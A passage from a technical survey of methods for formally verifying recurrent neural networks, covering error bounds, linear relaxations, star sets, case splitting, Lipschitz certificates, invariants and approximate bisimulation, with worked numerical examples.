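| 0.01 | 19 | 361 | 6 × 10¹² |
| 0.001 | 59 | 3,481 | 5 × 10¹⁷ |

Ten ReLU units have at most 1,024 patterns. Using longer pieces where the tanh curve is flatter reduces the number of pieces per unit from 59 to about 35, but ten units still allow about 3 × 10¹⁵ combinations.

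Hybrid zonotopes, which Zhang and Xu use for exact analysis of ReLU networks, describe all the combinations together, so a verifier does not have to list them. But the solver may have to search through the yes/no choices that this description contains. At each step, an undecided ReLU unit needs one choice, and a tanh unit with 59 pieces needs up to six.

### How the error grows

Let L be the largest factor by which one step of the network can stretch the distance between two states. If the converted machine is at most E away from the network before a step, it is at most LE + e away afterwards. Starting from zero, the bound after t steps is

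e(Lᵗ − 1)/(L − 1)

The tanh doubling machine has L = 2, because tanh(2h) has slope 2 at zero. With e = 0.01, the bound is 0.07 after three steps, 1.27 after seven and 2.55 after eight. The state space from −1 to 1 has width 2, so the bound is uninformative from step 8 onwards. Reducing e to 0.001 only delays this to step 11, and for ten units it multiplies the number of combinations by about 80,000.

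For most starting states the bound is far too pessimistic. Near 0.9575, where the positive runs settle, the slope is about 0.17, so errors shrink to about a sixth of their size at each step. Near zero, however, a small error can change where the run settles. From h = 0.001 the true next state is about 0.002, and an error of −0.01 makes it about −0.008. The true run then goes to 0.9575 and the disturbed one to about −0.96.

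If L is below 1, the bound never exceeds e/(1 − L). With e = 0.01 and L = 0.5, the error stays below 0.02.

### Two lines for each unit

A method that needs less computation encloses each unit's curve between just two straight lines, one above and one below. Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019) used this method in *POPQORN* to give what they believed were the first robustness guarantees for recurrent networks, including LSTMs.

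The lines are useful because they preserve the dependencies between quantities. Suppose an input x lies between 0 and 1 and the output is tanh(x) − 0.7x. If we bound the two terms separately, tanh(x) lies between 0 and 0.762 and 0.7x between 0 and 0.7, so the output lies between −0.7 and 0.762. But on this range tanh(x) also lies between the lines 0.762x and 0.786x + 0.069. Subtracting 0.7x from both lines shows that the output lies between 0 and about 0.155. The true range is from 0 to 0.117.

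For a recurrent classifier whose inputs can each vary by a limited amount, the method works as follows:

1. Calculate the range of every unit's weighted sum at the first step, and choose an upper and a lower line for that range.
2. Use these lines to calculate the ranges at the second step, and continue to the last step.
3. Write the score of a class as a weighted sum of the final hidden values. To bound it from above, replace each hidden value by its upper line if its weight is positive and by its lower line if its weight is negative.
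4. Each line depends on a weighted sum of the previous hidden values and the current input. Substitute that sum and repeat, back to the first step.

The result is a linear function of the inputs that is never below the score, and a simple formula gives its maximum over the permitted inputs. The same procedure with the lines exchanged gives a lower bound. The classification is certain if the lower bound for the correct class is above the upper bound for every other class. Ko and colleagues use binary search to find the largest input change for which this holds.

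The gates of an LSTM multiply two varying quantities, as in σ(v)·tanh(z), so the method encloses each product between two planes instead of two lines. It finds the planes by numerical optimisation, which takes much longer than choosing lines. On a server with 16 graphics processors, calculating bounds for 1,000 samples took about four hours for LSTMs with four steps and a day for those with 14.

Ko and colleagues tested networks that read images of handwritten digits in 4, 7 or 14 parts. The table compares the largest change to each input number that they could certify as harmless with the smallest change for which an attack succeeded. Both are averages for networks with 32 units.

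| Network | Steps | Certified as harmless | Successful attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4 | 0.0190 | 0.2561 | 13 |
| Plain | 7 | 0.0131 | 0.2424 | 19 |
| Plain | 14 | 0.0083 | 0.2891 | 35 |
| LSTM | 4 | 0.0202 | 0.2546 | 13 |
| LSTM | 7 | 0.0165 | 0.2635 | 16 |
| LSTM | 14 | 0.0099 | 0.3148 | 32 |

The smallest harmful change lies between the two figures, so part of the gap may come from weak attacks. But attacks did not become consistently harder or easier as sequences got longer, while the certified change fell by half or more between 4 and 14 steps. This suggests the enclosures loosen with length.

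The method can also bound changes to the input at a single step. For a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they require, Ko and colleagues calculated how far each word's vector could move without changing the classification. In a question about an entity, "name" was among the three words with the smallest bounds. The bound covers replacing a word with another only if the new word's vector lies within that distance of the old one.

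### Star sets

The simplest enclosure is a box, which stores a separate range for each unit. Boxes can fail badly even when a network is very stable. Consider two units with the update

h₁′ = tanh(0.636(h₁ − h₂))
h₂′ = tanh(0.636(h₁ + h₂))

The weights turn the state by 45 degrees and shrink it by 10%, and tanh can only shrink it further, so every run approaches the origin. But a turned box no longer lines up with the axes, and the smallest upright box around it is larger than the original. If the verifier starts with both units between −0.1 and 0.1, its boxes grow at every step and approach the range from −0.73 to 0.73.

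Star sets avoid this problem. A star consists of a centre c, some vectors v₁, …, vₘ and a polytope P, and represents all the points

c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ

for which (α₁, …, αₘ) lies in P. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family*, a paper from 2023, gives the rules for calculating with stars. These rules show why stars suit neural networks. To apply an affine map, the verifier transforms the centre and the vectors and leaves P unchanged. To cut the star with a half-space, it adds one inequality to P. The star is empty exactly when P is. The constrained zonotopes that Aoshima and Usui propose are stars whose P is a box cut by linear equations.

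A star is a convex polytope, so it cannot represent the curve that tanh produces. The verifier can enclose that curve by giving each unit's output a new coordinate and adding the unit's upper and lower lines to P as inequalities. For the two rotating units, the star turns with the state, so the verifier only needs to enclose the slight bending near the origin.

The verification tool NNV uses stars. *NNV* (2020) reports that its exact method is much faster with stars than with ordinary polyhedra, because affine maps and cuts are easier to compute with them. When a network controls a physical process, stars also preserve the relation between the process and the control signal, because both share the same coordinates.

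Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023) extended this approach to recurrent networks in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability*. They report that their exact method is 10 times faster than earlier ones and their over-approximating method 100 to 5,000 times faster. *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (2023) applies stars to LSTMs, using a single star to represent every permitted version of an input sequence.

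### Splitting the units that matter most

When an enclosure is too loose to settle a question, the verifier can divide the problem into cases. Lin and Hong start from Ko and colleagues' bounds. When a unit's weighted sum can be either positive or negative, they split the problem into one case where the sum is at least zero and another where it is at most zero. In each case the verifier draws new lines over the shorter range and recalculates all the later steps. The claim holds if it holds in both cases.

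In their illustration, a classifier's correct class has a lower bound of 0.18 and its closest rival has an upper bound of 0.21, so the check fails. At the first step, one unit's sum can range from −0.04 to 0.09. Splitting this range at zero changes the two bounds to 0.23 and 0.19 in the positive case and to 0.27 and 0.17 in the negative case. The check now passes in both cases, so no other unit needs splitting.

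Zero is the best place to split a ReLU unit, since each case is then exact. For tanh and sigmoid units, the best place depends on the range. Lin and Hong therefore also describe a slower rule that splits the unit where the total area between the upper and lower lines is smallest. They used this rule for LSTMs.

A network with 128 units and 45 steps has up to 5,760 places to split, and each split can double the number of cases. Lin and Hong rank the units whose range crosses zero using SHAP, which estimates how much each part of a network contributes to an output. They split the top five in order of time, because an early split tightens the ranges at all later steps. Five levels of splitting require at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 splits.

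They tested each network on 50 samples and raised the permitted change per step from 0.005 in increments of 0.001 until the unsplit method first failed. A sample counts as recovered if splitting proves the classification safe at that value. The counts therefore show how often splitting extends the guarantee by at least one increment, which may be a very small improvement. For networks that read pen strokes, splitting recovered the following numbers out of 50:

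| Steps | 16 units: tanh / ReLU | 32 units: tanh / ReLU | 64 units: tanh / ReLU | 128 units: tanh / ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 / 20 | 19 / 24 | 9 / 10 | 3 / 4 |
| 35 | 21 / 15 | 11 / 17 | 4 / 6 | 0 / 4 |
| 40 | 22 / 13 | 2 / 17 | 2 / 7 | 0 / 3 |
| 45 | 16 / 5 | 9 / 11 | 6 / 3 | 1 / 6 |

For tanh networks with 128 units, splitting recovered 4 of 200 samples across the four lengths. Splitting worked better on shorter sequences. On colour images divided into 8 parts, it recovered 30 of 50 samples for a tanh network with 64 units, but with 32 parts it recovered only 4.

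Lin and Hong attribute the decline to the fixed number of splits, which removes a smaller share of the error in a longer or wider network. Narrow tanh networks often did better than ReLU networks of the same size. In wide networks, ReLU usually had a small advantage because splitting a ReLU unit removes its approximation error entirely.

The LSTMs were much smaller, with at most 32 units and seven steps:

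| Steps | Samples on which the unsplit method failed | Recovered by splitting | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 127 | 70 | 55% |
| 2 | 176 | 112 | 64% |
| 4 | 200 | 89 | 45% |
| 7 | 200 | 42 | 21% |

These figures are totals across four network sizes, with 50 samples each. Each step adds more gates to enclose, so recovery falls at much shorter lengths than in the plain networks. With 32 units and seven steps, splitting recovered 8 of 50 samples.

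Splitting always took longer than the unsplit method, especially for tanh. A larger budget might recover more samples, but the number of cases can grow exponentially. An unrecovered sample may still be safe, because the method is sound but incomplete.

### Bounding the network's sensitivity

A verifier can also bound how much the output changes when the input changes, without following a set of states. A Lipschitz constant of a network is a number L such that moving the input by a distance d never moves the output by more than Ld. For example, if L = 3, changing the whole input sequence by a distance of 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.3. The bound holds around every input sequence of the given length, so the verifier does not need a separate calculation for each sample.

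In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025) calculate such a constant, L, by unrolling the network. When the input to tanh changes, the output changes in the same direction and by no more than the input. They write this as a quadratic inequality for each unit at each step. They then solve a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem with constraints on matrices, to find the smallest L that this method can prove from the inequalities.

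They tested the method on 100 tanh networks that predict the water levels in three connected tanks. The true constant is unknown, so they also searched for inputs to which the networks were especially sensitive. For a single step, the proved bound was less than 1% above the highest sensitivity found. For long sequences, up to 100 steps, the gap was about 30%. Ten million random trials found much lower sensitivities than a targeted search, so random testing could make a network look safer than it is.

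Unlike some earlier methods, this one treats the initial hidden state as part of the input. Errors in that state matter most at the beginning of a run, so they are important for controllers that often restart their network. Restricting the inputs to values between −1 and 1 lowered the bounds by only 1.1% on average.

The results depend on Hamelbeck and Schiffer's training method, which required the recurrent weights to shrink every difference between two hidden states. Without some form of stability, there may be no constant that works for all sequence lengths. The tanh doubling machine has no such constant. Two runs that start at −0.001 and 0.001 end up about 1.9 apart, nearly a thousand times their original distance, and starting them closer to zero makes this factor as large as we like.

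### Checks of fixed length and properties of all runs

Most of these results concern local robustness, so a certificate for one sample over 45 steps doesn't cover another sample or a 46th step. A Lipschitz constant isn't restricted to one sample, but it limits only how much outputs can differ and doesn't show that they are correct. None of these guarantees proves that the network meets the control-rod requirement.

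The main annual competition for neural network verifiers does not fill this gap. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 benchmarks with 3,618 problems. None of the networks it describes is recurrent, though it lacks descriptions of a few benchmarks. According to their developers, three of the top five tools (α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and NNV) support recurrent networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the regular track, but this does not show how well it would do on recurrent networks.

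One of the benchmarks, cersyve, does concern runs of unlimited length. Each of its networks combines a controller, a model of the system it controls, and a function that marks some states as safe. The verifier has to show that every marked state satisfies the safety constraint and that one step from a marked state always leads to a marked state. The marked states then form an inductive invariant, so checking a single step on a feedforward network proves that every run starting from a marked state stays safe. The same approach can work for a recurrent network, since its update rule is a feedforward network too.

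### Invariants that absorb the error

For example, the tanh doubling machine's update maps the interval from 0.5 to 1 into the smaller interval from 0.76 to 0.97. This proves that once h is at least 0.5, it stays at least 0.5, however long the run.

The earlier error bound became useless at step 8, but this proof still works if the verifier replaces tanh with an enclosure whose lower limit is less than 0.26 too low. Errors do not build up, because each step of the proof starts again from the whole interval. The invariant also holds when the network takes an input x, with the update h′ = tanh(2h + x), as long as x never falls below −0.45.

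Enclosure can also end a calculation that would otherwise continue forever. For the network h′ = tanh(h + x), with x between −0.1 and 0.1 and h starting at 0, the exact reachable intervals keep growing towards about ±0.612 without reaching it. The verifier can instead try a slightly larger interval, from −0.62 to 0.62. One step from there gives at most tanh(0.72), about 0.617, and by symmetry at least about −0.617. The interval is therefore an invariant, and this single calculation proves that h never leaves it.

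This method can also prove some liveness properties. If the doubling machine starts anywhere between 0.001 and 1, ten interval calculations show that h is above 0.72 after ten steps. Together with the invariant, this proves "eventually always h ≥ 0.5" for all these starting states. Proving it for every positive starting state still requires a ranking function.

In a network with many units, the difficulty is finding a suitable invariant. A box is often too crude. For the rotating units, every disc centred at the origin is an invariant, but interval calculations cannot confirm that any box centred there with equal sides shorter than 1.46 is one. For ReLU networks, Jacoby and colleagues search for bounds that are linear in time. In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis*, Zhang, Shinn and colleagues combine polytopes with a search for invariants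 and with refinement. They study networks that neuroscientists train on decision-making tasks also given to people and animals.

### Approximate bisimulation

We can also obtain results about all runs by building a finite machine that stays close to the network. An exact bisimulation requires matching states to have the same labels. Pola and Di Benedetto use a version with a tolerance ε. Two states match if their outputs differ by at most ε and, for every step from either state, the other has a step such that the resulting states also match.

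Their own method covers piecewise-affine systems. In each round it cuts the regions according to where their points can go, then splits them further so that the largest region shrinks by at least a chosen factor. They prove that the resulting finite machine can match every run of the system to within the width of its largest region, so the error approaches zero as the rounds continue. However, the finite machine may also have runs that the real system cannot match.

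For a contracting network, a simple grid works in both directions. A network is contracting if each step multiplies the distance between any two states by at most some λ below 1. Here the distance is the largest difference in any coordinate. Divide the state space into cells of width η and define a finite machine that starts at the centre of a cell, applies the network's update and moves to the centre of the cell that contains the result. This rounding changes each coordinate by at most η/2. If the finite machine is within ε of the network before a step, it is within λε + η/2 afterwards, which is at most ε if

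ε ≥ η/(2(1 − λ))

The two machines then stay within ε of each other forever. The network is safe if the finite machine always stays more than ε away from the bad states, and unsafe if the finite machine ever goes more than ε deep into them. The cases in between remain undecided.

On the interval from 0.5 to 1, the tanh doubling machine contracts with λ = 0.84, so a grid of 50 cells, each 0.01 wide, approximates it to within about 0.031. The method fails over the whole range from −1 to 1 because the machine doubles small distances near zero.

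The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of units. With λ = 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.1, the cells can be 0.1 wide, which gives 20 cells per unit. A network with 16 units needs 20¹⁶ cells, or about 7 × 10²⁰. With λ = 0.9 and the same tolerance, the cells must be 0.02 wide, and the network needs 10³² of them. Inputs add to the work, because the finite machine needs a transition for every distinguishable input.

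Contraction also limits what a network can remember. If two runs receive the same inputs, the difference between their hidden states after t steps is at most λᵗ times the original difference. With λ = 0.9, less than 1% remains after 50 steps. The doubling machine remembers for ever whether it started above or below zero, but only because it pushes nearby states apart.
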